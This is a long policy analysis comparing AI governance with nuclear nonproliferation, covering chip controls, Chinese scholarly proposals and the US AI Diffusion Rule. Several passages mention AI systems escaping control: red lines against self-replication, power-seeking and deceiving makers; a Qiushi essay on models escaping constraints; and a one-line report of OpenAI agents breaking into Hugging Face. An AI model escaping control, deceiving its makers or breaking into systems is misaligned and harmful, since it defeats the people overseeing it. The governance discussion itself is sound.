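The claim that AI governance is a patchwork describes what governments have done so far. A supporter of an IAEA for AI could accept it and reply that the patchwork is the problem. Nuclear governance is also less unified than the contrast with AI requires. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes it too as a patchwork, one that grew over decades in response to crises.

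### Two exceptional technologies and a second Cold War

Su and Jia then ask why so many able people make the comparison, and they blame two errors. One, which they call the disruptive-technology error, is to group AI with nuclear technology because each stood out from everything else in its own age. But that similarity doesn't show how either one works. Su and Jia cite structure mapping, a theory from cognitive science which holds that a good analogy matches the relations between the parts of two things and not just their surface features.

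Su and Jia think the error does practical harm. It turns AI into a security question, so open publication looks like a leak, as in the arguments over whether OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek should release their models. It also draws money and attention away from other fields. They note that before 2022 many people doubted AI would matter so much, so nobody should be confident of recognising the next great technology early.

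The diagnosis is only partly fair to people who compare the two technologies. Su and Jia themselves report that these people also cite the technologies' civilian and military uses and the risk of catastrophe. If AI could cause a catastrophe, it would have more in common with nuclear weapons than being exceptional.

The Cold War error is to treat US-China relations as a repeat of US-Soviet relations. The United States and the Soviet Union led two blocs that traded little with each other and competed for global supremacy. Su and Jia describe today's world as multipolar, with China and the United States deeply dependent on each other's economies and supply chains. They also point out that scares such as the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments into managing nuclear risk, and that AI had produced no comparable scare when they wrote.

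They cite the export-control framework that Washington issued in January 2025 as an example of the error in practice, saying it barred China, Russia and North Korea from advanced chips, model weights and cloud computing. They expect such a blockade to speed up the target's own industry, and they offer DeepSeek's open models as proof that it cannot work. But a Chinese company giving its model away shows only that finished models cross borders easily, not that advanced chips do.

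Su and Jia argue that some people choose the wrong analogy on purpose. They distinguish people who base a policy on lessons from history from those who already have a policy and look for history to support it. They accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War comparison in this second way, to mobilise opinion at home and harden policy towards China, but they quote no speech or document as evidence.

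Other analogies, including Su and Jia's, are open to the same suspicion of being chosen for their effect. Chinese state television used the 1963 hotline to argue for talks with Washington. Su and Jia advise experts speaking to the public to choose comparisons that do not cause panic. They suggest the internet, biotechnology, electricity, the steam engine, food safety, and aspartame and polyethylene, which are ingredients in many other products. They defend this by arguing that a range of partial comparisons makes it obvious that none fits completely, which is reasonable as long as people do use several.

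### The same objection outside China

Su and Jia name the American political scientist Michael Horowitz among scholars whose long study of nuclear questions leads them to compare AI with nuclear technology without noticing. But in June 2025 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, criticized the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers.

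Horowitz and Kahn begin, much as Su and Jia do, with the breadth of AI's uses. They then argue that AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium that is "excludable", meaning that its owners can keep it from others. Their third argument, which does not appear in the Chinese article, is that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines or aircraft carriers does. They allow that superintelligence might one day change this.

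The NPT could sort states by a single event, a nuclear explosion. If AI capability is a matter of degree, with no comparable event, any line between the haves and the have-nots will be partly arbitrary, and states just below it will have good reason to dispute it.

Horowitz and Kahn also call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which sounds like the Chinese complaint about hierarchy. But they object to an AI cartel because it would fail to stop the technology from spreading, not because it would be unjust. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they worry that talk of weapons distracts from AI's value to prosperity and national security.

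Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs and that few actors have enough compute to build advanced models. But they argue that inspectors can't separate peaceful from military work in AI as they can in nuclear technology. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, whereas an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone make a neurotoxin.

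Klyman and Piliero disagree with Su and Jia about the Cold War. They reject the nonproliferation model but still think the superpowers' experience offers lessons for AI. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, coded locks that restrict access to nuclear weapons, and Klyman and Piliero want Washington and Beijing to share AI safety technology similarly.

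How common the objection is among researchers can be judged from Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to derive lessons for governing AI. The search produced 43 works, which Hatz sorted by the problem they address:

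- the early development of a transformative technology
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Recurring difficulties in these works include the intangibility of software, the speed of AI development, the large role of private companies and the lack of agreement about the risks. Most analyses of an IAEA for AI stress the limits of the model, and many authors think it would be wrong to copy any single institution. Some expect a regime complex, a term Su and Jia also use.

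Hatz's selection of 43 works favours people who find nuclear history useful, because it leaves out writing that discusses the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, and writing that makes no recommendations for AI. Their doubts therefore carry more weight, but the review cannot show how many scholars reject the comparison outright. It also cannot show opinion in China, because Hatz searched in English.

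Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which one proposal adapts by having rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects if either makes a bid for dominance. It also supplies warnings such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Because statesmen once took such radical plans seriously, the comparison also makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

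None of these uses requires AI to behave like uranium, so Su and Jia's contrasts do not count against them. The contrasts do count against transferring nuclear controls directly to AI, though some researchers accept the differences and still keep the model. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* holds that nonproliferation may be a necessary foundation for governing AI, though possibly a less effective one than it has been for nuclear weapons. Some Chinese authors also borrow from nuclear control.

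### Whether chips can play the part of uranium

The main reply to all these critics is that they should focus on chips rather than code. Code spreads easily, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are scarce physical objects that people can count. Sastry and colleagues compare AI development with the production of nuclear material. Miners and processors turn ore into uranium concentrate, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or weapons material. Similarly, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model. Every step in both processes is slow and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor it.

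Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the match is inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. Chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive. But they may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

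Su and Jia come closer to this reply than their conclusion suggests. They say controls on AI should apply to the components and elements through which the technology spreads, not to its final forms and functions. Advanced chips fit that description well. But they also note that compute was not a bottleneck before large language models, and warn that nobody can foresee when such conditions will change again.

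The supply of chips has stayed concentrated. Scher and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors in them, and that two or three companies dominate the memory they need. They add that China has its own emerging supply chain. Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. According to the research group Epoch AI, five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Horowitz and Kahn may be right that the dominance of a few firms is temporary, but these figures show no sign of it ending soon.

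Counting the chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners the researchers could not identify. A gap that large would alarm a nuclear inspector, but the researchers who made the estimate had no inspection powers. The paper concludes that authorities could track new chips fairly reliably but would have difficulty finding small hidden facilities.

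Owning chips also reveals little about what the owner is doing with them. Epoch AI found that people outside the leading laboratories use much of the world's AI compute. Highly enriched uranium has far fewer peaceful uses, so possessing it reveals more.

Smuggling weakens the comparison but does not invalidate it. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also records evasion through third countries, but quotes Belfield as saying that export controls have been "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the most advanced chips. Nuclear controls have also been evaded, and North Korea built its bomb partly through illegal networks.

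Improvements in training weaken the analogy more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both ends of that range to a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time.

| Years from now | Chips needed at 3 times a year | Chips needed at 60 times a year |
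|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | about 33,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2 | about 11,000 | about 28 |
| 3 | about 3,700 | fewer than 1 |

The last figure casts doubt on whether the fastest rate could continue for long, but even the slowest rate would cut the requirement tenfold in a little over two years. A bomb physically requires a minimum amount of fissile material, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for AI.

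Access to chips can still determine who reaches a new level first, because the compute used at the frontier is also growing. Belfield notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it did to train GPT-2. A country short of chips may fall behind at the frontier while easily matching what the leaders could do a few years earlier. Chip controls are therefore suited to slowing the most advanced work, but they are little help against a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, since more and more actors will be able to reach that level. Belfield accepts that the case for chip-based institutions would be much weaker if training methods improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many sites.

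The uranium analogy largely fails once a developer has trained a model. Barnett estimates that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The published weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, so no inspector could be sure that every copy had been deleted. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to this. States that obtained bomb designs often still could not build a bomb, but someone who downloads a model's weights has the trained model.

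Distillation creates a similar gap even when a developer keeps its weights secret. A rival who distills a model gains some of the capability that the original developer used its chips to build, and needs only access to the product. Buying electricity from a nuclear power station, by contrast, does not help a customer learn to enrich uranium. Distillation still takes compute, and a copy need not match the original, so chip controls still have some effect. But an agency that wanted to stop distillation would have to monitor how people use models as well as where the chips are.

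Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, accepts that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research into better training methods as well as chip controls, and that governments would have to verify those limits abroad. This concession supports Su and Jia's claim that AI governance has to cover algorithms as well as hardware. It also shows how much a working version of the nuclear model might restrict the openness they value.

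Chips may not remain a bottleneck. Su and Jia take this as a reason not to build a regime on nuclear lines, but Barnett takes it as a reason to act while governments still can. Sastry and colleagues expect less from chip controls, which they say might influence when dangerous abilities spread and give societies time to prepare, but would not prevent the spread altogether. The NPT's cut-off date has not changed since 1968, whereas they recommend that regulators review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.

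## Chinese proposals that borrow from nuclear nonproliferation

Liao Fan objects to Western control of AI as strongly as the Global Times writers do, but still thinks governments can learn from nuclear nonproliferation. Liao directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. Liao's article *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理* appeared in the state newspaper Guangming Daily on 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's essay on slowing AI down, so it was not a reply.

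Much of the article is about monopoly. Liao writes that a few developed countries used their head start to restrict access to the core algorithms, the best computing power and the key data, and that they now export the technology, control the standards and keep the profits. Liao also accuses "individual countries" of acting out of a Cold War mentality by building exclusive blocs in chips, compute and large models.

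Liao divides AI's security risks into two kinds. The first comes from faults in the systems themselves, such as bias and security holes, which Liao would address through better technology and stricter industry regulation. The second comes from terrorist organisations and international criminal gangs, which can use open models and commercial services to launch cyberattacks, make deepfakes or produce dangerous materials. To counter the second kind, Liao wants governments to share information and their regulators to work together across borders, and suggests in a single clause that they could draw on the international nuclear nonproliferation regime when designing this cooperation.

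Liao doesn't say which part of the nonproliferation regime would be useful, and proposes no inspectors, licences or compute thresholds. In the same paragraph, Liao opposes using "security" as a reason to limit other countries' legitimate right to develop AI.

ChinaTechNews' English-language report *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) makes the article sound much bolder than it is. According to its headline, Beijing is demanding United Nations controls to smash Western monopolies, but Liao is a scholar making a suggestion, and the call for the United Nations to lead comes in a separate passage that is not about nuclear weapons. The report also connects the nonproliferation model with monitoring misuse, whereas Liao mentions monitoring only in a general list of safety measures.

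The nonproliferation regime is much broader than the NPT. It includes Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Liao doesn't name the resolution, but it fits the suggestion better than the treaty does, because it gives nuclear and non-nuclear states the same duty.

### Six papers on misuse by non-state actors

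Six Chinese scholars examined the same danger at greater length in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published in March. The collection followed February talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. The scholars look to quite different precedents.

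| Author | Precedent | What the author would take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng Lefeng | Nuclear nonproliferation | Agreement among great powers on intolerable dangers, and each state's responsibility for what happens on its territory |
| Sun Chenghao | Export controls | Shared controls on powerful models and key equipment, and checks on cloud customers |
| Lu Chuanying | The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | A binding convention with regular reviews and a fund to help countries comply |
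| Qi Haotian | Global public health | Early warning, information sharing and networks of specialists |
| Li Qiang | China's own regulation | Government supervision, company duties, industry standards and public reporting |
| Xiao Qian | None in particular | Release of models in stages, according to what they can do |

Zheng, a doctoral student at the Tsinghua centre, also cites the NPT but, unlike Su and Jia, doesn't complain that it created a hierarchy. Zheng is interested in how a treaty written for states also came to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists, and gives three reasons. Governments tightly controlled the key materials and technology. Export controls, nuclear security conventions and rules on nuclear material made each state answerable for its own laboratories, companies and citizens. The major nuclear powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

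Zheng says this experience is very hard to copy, because AI spreads too easily for numerical limits or controls on materials to work. Zheng therefore argues that nonproliferation in AI should mean many countries cooperating to prevent the most dangerous uses. Under this proposal, China and the United States would agree on a list of red lines in areas such as biological and cyber risks, then persuade other countries to accept it through the United Nations.

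Zheng keeps the great-power agreement and the responsibility of states, but drops control of materials. The general agreement that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable has held mainly because terrorist groups have difficulty getting enriched uranium, and it would not stop a group that already had some. Without that control, a ban on dangerous uses of AI would rely much more on catching people in time or punishing them afterwards. Zheng accepts that governments need new tools for this but doesn't describe them.

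In a paper on terrorists' use of language models, Sun, a researcher at the same centre, proposes putting powerful models and key equipment under multilateral export controls and asks governments to coordinate their supervision of open models. Since a terrorist group could rent computing power instead of buying chips, cloud companies would have to check the background of customers who train large models. Sun also suggests adapting an American programme that approves trusted foreign buyers of controlled goods. This is close to how nuclear suppliers operate, although Sun doesn't make the comparison.

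Sun also finds some use in the export-control framework that the United States issued in January 2025, which Su and Jia treat as a clear example of Cold War thinking. Sun agrees that current export rules mostly serve to win a technological competition, but says they also help keep powerful models away from unidentified users. Few Chinese writers on AI controls accept that an American restriction aimed partly at China might also do some good.

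Sun's own evidence of the threat does not support so strong a remedy, though. Sun describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental. The cases in the paper include a video with an AI-generated newsreader after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, and a man who talked with a chatbot companion for weeks before trying to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. Neither case required a frontier model, so export controls on the most powerful systems would not have prevented them.

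Xiao, the centre's deputy director, has better evidence of what might come, from a RAND report of December 2025. RAND's researchers found that three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on a step in reconstructing a live virus. One of the three, Llama 3.1 405B, had open weights. Xiao argues that before publishing a model's weights, developers should test whether non-experts could misuse it, and restrict it if it has shown dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear abilities or advanced deception. Xiao still wants them to publish models that offer only general reasoning or help with programming.

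Lu and Qi disagree about how strict the rules should be. Lu, of Tongji University, wants a binding convention with minimum standards for the safety review of open models. Qi, of Peking University, warns that purely restrictive rules could stifle legitimate innovation and hinder latecomers' development, and would rather strengthen regulators than place broad limits on the spread of AI. Qi also points out that AI tools for designing organisms become very dangerous only when combined with weakly supervised laboratories, materials that cross borders, and practical know-how circulating online. If Qi is right, a government could reduce the danger considerably by regulating laboratories and suppliers, without restricting AI.

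Zheng and Qi first published their papers in English, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written jointly by members of the American and Chinese delegations to a long-running dialogue. Both were looking for proposals their American counterparts might accept, so the papers may be better evidence of what Chinese experts think the two countries could agree on than of the balance of opinion in Beijing.

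### Lessons from arms control between rivals

Chinese interest in nuclear precedents is older than the proposals for an IAEA for AI. *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理*, by Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen, Chen Qi and Chen Jin, reviewed ideas for controlling military AI in March 2023, two months before OpenAI's founders published their proposal for such an agency. It described three routes: arms control between great powers, a campaign by non-governmental organisations to ban fully autonomous weapons, and restraint by the engineers who build the technology.

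The nuclear lessons are part of the first route and come from talks between Washington and Moscow. Zhu and colleagues cite scholars who say decades of negotiation produced channels for dialogue, measures of restraint and common rules. Two of these scholars, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, suggest a treaty limiting AI weapons, a non-binding code of conduct, or an agreement among the main powers to restrict certain weapons. They think governments could pursue all three at once.

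Zhu and colleagues do not expect any of the routes to dominate soon. They note that governments still lack an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it hard to say what a ban would cover. Their most specific suggestion is that China and the United States might agree not to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

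In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan, two participants in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, built on that principle in papers summarised in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They worry that an AI system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the other country would have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The "safeguards" in the headline are not like the IAEA's inspections. Jiang has also criticised the NPT as a hierarchy.

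Jiang would forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack their command systems, and would also protect infrastructure such as power grids, banks and hospitals. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", since otherwise each could use the phrase for a different degree of machine autonomy. Sisson would require a human to authorise any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

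Jiang also proposes a dedicated military hotline for one government to tell the other that an incident was accidental or still under investigation. The existing military line has a poor record. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A hotline for incidents that unfold in minutes would need officers with permission to answer it. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, though Xi and Trump later agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

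Jiang proposes these restraints on states without apparent discomfort. They would bind China and the United States equally but let both train any model they liked, and they would place no obligations on countries without advanced AI.

### Thresholds that Chinese scientists have signed

Some of China's best-known AI experts have endorsed controls that reach much further into how companies develop AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together to write joint statements. Signatories of the statement from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Xue Lan, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua.

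The signatories agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things. To enforce the red lines, the signatories asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. They also wanted a country's access to world markets to depend on whether an international audit found that its rules met global standards.

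The signatories recalled how scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to avert a thermonuclear catastrophe. They also wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from proliferating while giving everyone broad access to the benefits of AI, a bargain close to the NPT's. But each government would keep its own register, and the same thresholds would apply in the United States and Kenya. The market penalty is most likely to provoke comparisons with the treaty, because countries with large markets could use it to shut others out.

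The signatures show that prominent Chinese experts can accept thresholds and outside audits, but do not commit the Chinese government. Yao and Xue, with the AI ethics researcher Zeng Yi, are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its creation as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. Even so, Xue asked for much less when writing for a state newspaper in October 2026.

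In that article, *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* (2026), Xue complains that national safety institutes have divided into camps, and proposes that countries recognise one another's safety tests. Xue would leave technical matters to standards bodies and research institutes, and the most sensitive questions to talks between great powers or small groups of states. The article does not propose registering training runs or imposing a market penalty, and it does not use a nuclear model. These omissions do not show that Xue has changed position, because a newspaper article has a different purpose from a scientists' statement.

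*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gathers other Chinese warnings. Yao has said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, as well as the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI wants governments to restrain AI and chose its quotations to show that China is willing to talk. Most of the quotations express alarm or call for cooperation in general terms, and few specify what a government should be able to forbid.

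### Qiushi accepts the danger

Official warnings grew stronger in November 2026, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* under the name Qing Yuan. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Qing adds that no country can contain such risks alone.

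In response, Qing calls for red lines that nobody may cross, without saying what they are, and for systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The essay proposes no nuclear-style mechanism such as an inspectorate, licence, register of training runs or compute threshold. Qing's reason for not borrowing is that AI is unlike any existing technology and its future is highly uncertain, so governments have no mature experience to copy. This position is closer to Su and Jia's than to Liao's.

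Qing shares the complaint about exclusion. Citing the World Bank, Qing says a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. The essay criticises export controls and small clubs that bypass the United Nations, warns against creating a "new historical injustice" and opposes imposing a single model of regulation on every country.

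Because rival blocs are unlikely to agree on much soon, Qing would have governments build trust through less sensitive work, including climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, before moving on to harder subjects. That may be realistic, but sharing storm forecasts would not teach governments how to check whether a laboratory has kept control of its models. Qing's own examples suggest a better starting point, a common rule for reporting flaws in AI models. In 2026 a single flaw in a widely used open model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and differing national reporting rules delayed the response. A common rule would be modest and technical, and would still address a real AI risk.

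### Terrorists are an easier target than states

Liao, Zheng and Sun all apply the lessons of nonproliferation to terrorists and criminals. A Chinese author might prefer this focus because no government claims a right to let terrorists build biological weapons, so a rule against it doesn't place some states above others. Zheng makes this point explicitly, writing that cooperation on misuse carries less ideological weight because it aims to limit the most dangerous uses of AI, not the other side's ability to develop it.

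The evidence for a general pattern is thin, however. The Tsinghua paper dealt with non-state actors because that was the subject of the collection, so its choice of target is little evidence of a wider preference. Liao was free to choose a target, but gave the idea only one clause. Jiang's red lines and the Beijing statement also show that Chinese experts will accept nuclear-style limits on states. All of these proposals avoid a rule that binds some states and exempts others. Targeting terrorists is one way to do this, and placing equal limits on both great powers is another.

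Focusing on terrorists also leaves out the danger that Qing describes. A model that escapes human control would most likely escape from the company that built it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Li Qiang, of the China University of Political Science and Law, closes this gap in a footnote by defining non-state actors to include companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as terrorists and hackers. Under that definition, controls on non-state actors would cover nearly everyone who develops frontier AI.

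Controls based on even a narrow definition would still affect states. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot give them to a university in Nairobi while withholding them from a criminal gang, so an international rule against publishing would deny them to the university too. Sun, Lu and Xiao all propose some control over open models, though none of them aims to restrict other countries. Sun's checks on cloud customers raise a similar difficulty, because a company looking for terrorists would have to decide which foreign researchers seemed suspicious, and its government could tell it which countries to worry about.

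China has a lot to lose from limits on open weights. Wang Junsheng, another scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, reports in *让人工智能技术更好造福人类社会* (2026) that people around the world have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. Wang credits DeepSeek and similar models with breaking certain countries' technological monopoly. From that point of view, an international limit on open weights would restrict one of the main ways poorer countries obtain advanced AI and would protect American companies that sell access to closed models. Liao names open models as one way terrorists obtain AI, but does not say whether to restrict the models.

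Xiao's staged release is the best answer to this objection, since it would hold back only models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests. How much it would restrict depends on whether developers can separate those abilities from useful ones. Klyman and Piliero's example of an AI system that can help design both drugs and neurotoxins suggests that in chemistry and biology they often can't. As models improve, more will probably fail the tests, and the models held back will be the ones other countries most want. Those countries could still pay to use a restricted model through its developer's service, but the developer or its government could cut them off at any time.

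## Who falls on which side of the line

A control aimed at terrorists does not have to rank states, but the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 export-control framework that Su and Jia criticise, ranked them by name. The rule was a US regulation rather than an international agreement, so it was not an IAEA for AI. Still, it is the closest any government has come to formally dividing the world into AI haves and have-nots. The US government abandoned the rule four months later, citing this division as one of its reasons.

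### Three groups of countries

The Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule a week before it left office. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies could sell unlimited advanced chips to 18 allies and partners. Most other countries could buy up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. China and other "countries of concern" could not get them for training advanced AI. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counted about 150 countries in the middle group.

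| | 18 allies and partners | About 150 countries in the middle | China, Russia and other countries of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | No limit | 50,000 GPUs per country for 2025–27, or 100,000 after an agreement with Washington | Presumption of denial |
| Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs | No licence | No licence, and no effect on the quota | No exemption |
| Trusted data-centre companies | "Universal" status, covering sites in many countries | "National" status, with up to 320,000 GPUs each over two years | Neither status |
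| Weights of the most advanced closed models | Available under security conditions | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set the quotas in units of processing performance. A chip's units equal its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 has 15,840 units. BIS (2025) allowed each middle country 790 million units, or about 49,900 H100s. A chip twice as fast used twice as much of the quota, so a country could not get around the limit by buying faster chips.

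The rule also applied to companies' operations abroad, so a data centre in Germany owned by a Chinese company counted as Chinese. Even the allies ranked below the United States, because American companies with universal status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. All companies with that status could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it.

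The favoured list included Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It excluded Poland, a NATO member, as well as India and Singapore. Of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Britain and France were at the top, and Russia and China were at the bottom.

Countries in the middle group could improve their position only with Washington's consent. An agreement on export controls, clean energy and technology security doubled a country's quota but did not move it into the first group. BIS planned to review the quotas each year and gave no figures for after 2027.

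Only the American government could change the list of countries, but a Chinese laboratory could affect which models were controlled. BIS controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, except those trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model then available. If DeepSeek or another Chinese company released a better open model, the threshold would rise.

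### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded the next day that the United States "chooses to split the world into tiers", giving access to countries close to it and barring the rest (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). He said the real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own scientific progress. China Daily used a stronger word in English, quoting Guo as saying that Washington was "imposing hierarchy in the AI field" (Mo, *China voices opposition to US new export rules*, 2025).

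Guo did not mention the NPT, but his charge closely resembles the treaty comparison and is arguably harsher. The treaty's 1967 cut-off applied regardless of who was friendly with whom, and China qualified even though it was on bad terms with both superpowers. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries by their closeness to Washington, a test China had no prospect of passing.

The Commerce Ministry had objected a day earlier on more practical grounds. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* reports the ministry's complaint that the rule extended American law to other countries' business and hindered third parties' normal trade with China. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025) adds that the ministry also cited complaints from American technology companies. The emphasis on third parties makes sense because American chip controls had already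 applied to China since October 2022, so the rule changed much more for Brazil or Malaysia than for China.

Chinese officials and experts in *US export control on AI tech draws criticism* (Fan, 2025) already expected the rule to push Chinese companies to spend more on chips of their own. The government-affiliated think tank CCID translated the whole framework for Chinese departments, and its translator's note of May 2025 describes the rule without denouncing it.

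Many writers outside China shared Guo's reading. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) also described a divide between AI "haves" and "have nots", with each country's place depending on its willingness to side with the United States against China. In *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, a comment for the German think tank MERICS, Hmaidi and Chang described a world split into the good, the bad and those forced to choose sides.

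The Trump administration then made much the same criticism. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), published on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rescission removed this middle group but left China's status unchanged, and the same announcement warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models.

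### Sorting purchases instead of countries

In March 2026 the Trump administration considered a rule that would have sorted buyers by order size. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that draft regulations would require American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0" in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026).

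*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, sets out the levels in the administration's draft as the press had reported them. Orders below 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a limited exemption, while larger ones would need Washington's approval before the buyer could apply for a licence. For projects above 200,000 chips, the host government would have to give security assurances and the buyer would have to make a matching investment in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March without explanation.

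These levels do not name any country, yet the Fudan writers think worse of Trump's approach than of Biden's rule, which they call largely defensive. They object that a country's ability to train its own frontier models might depend on the White House, and that American officials might claim a right to enter data centres abroad and read operating logs. They are partly guessing from existing American practice, since the government never published the draft.

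The main objection holds whatever the details were. If one state issues all the permits and never needs one itself, it has a higher status than the others, even when the rule classifies only purchases. The Fudan commentary quotes a related point from Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration. Khan thought the rule could help prevent the spread of the technology, but worried that a worldwide licence requirement would serve as leverage over allies.

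### The same ceiling for everyone

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft cites the NPT as a precedent and credits it with limiting the number of nuclear states. Unlike the NPT, which gives nuclear and non-nuclear states different duties, it would set the same limits for every member.

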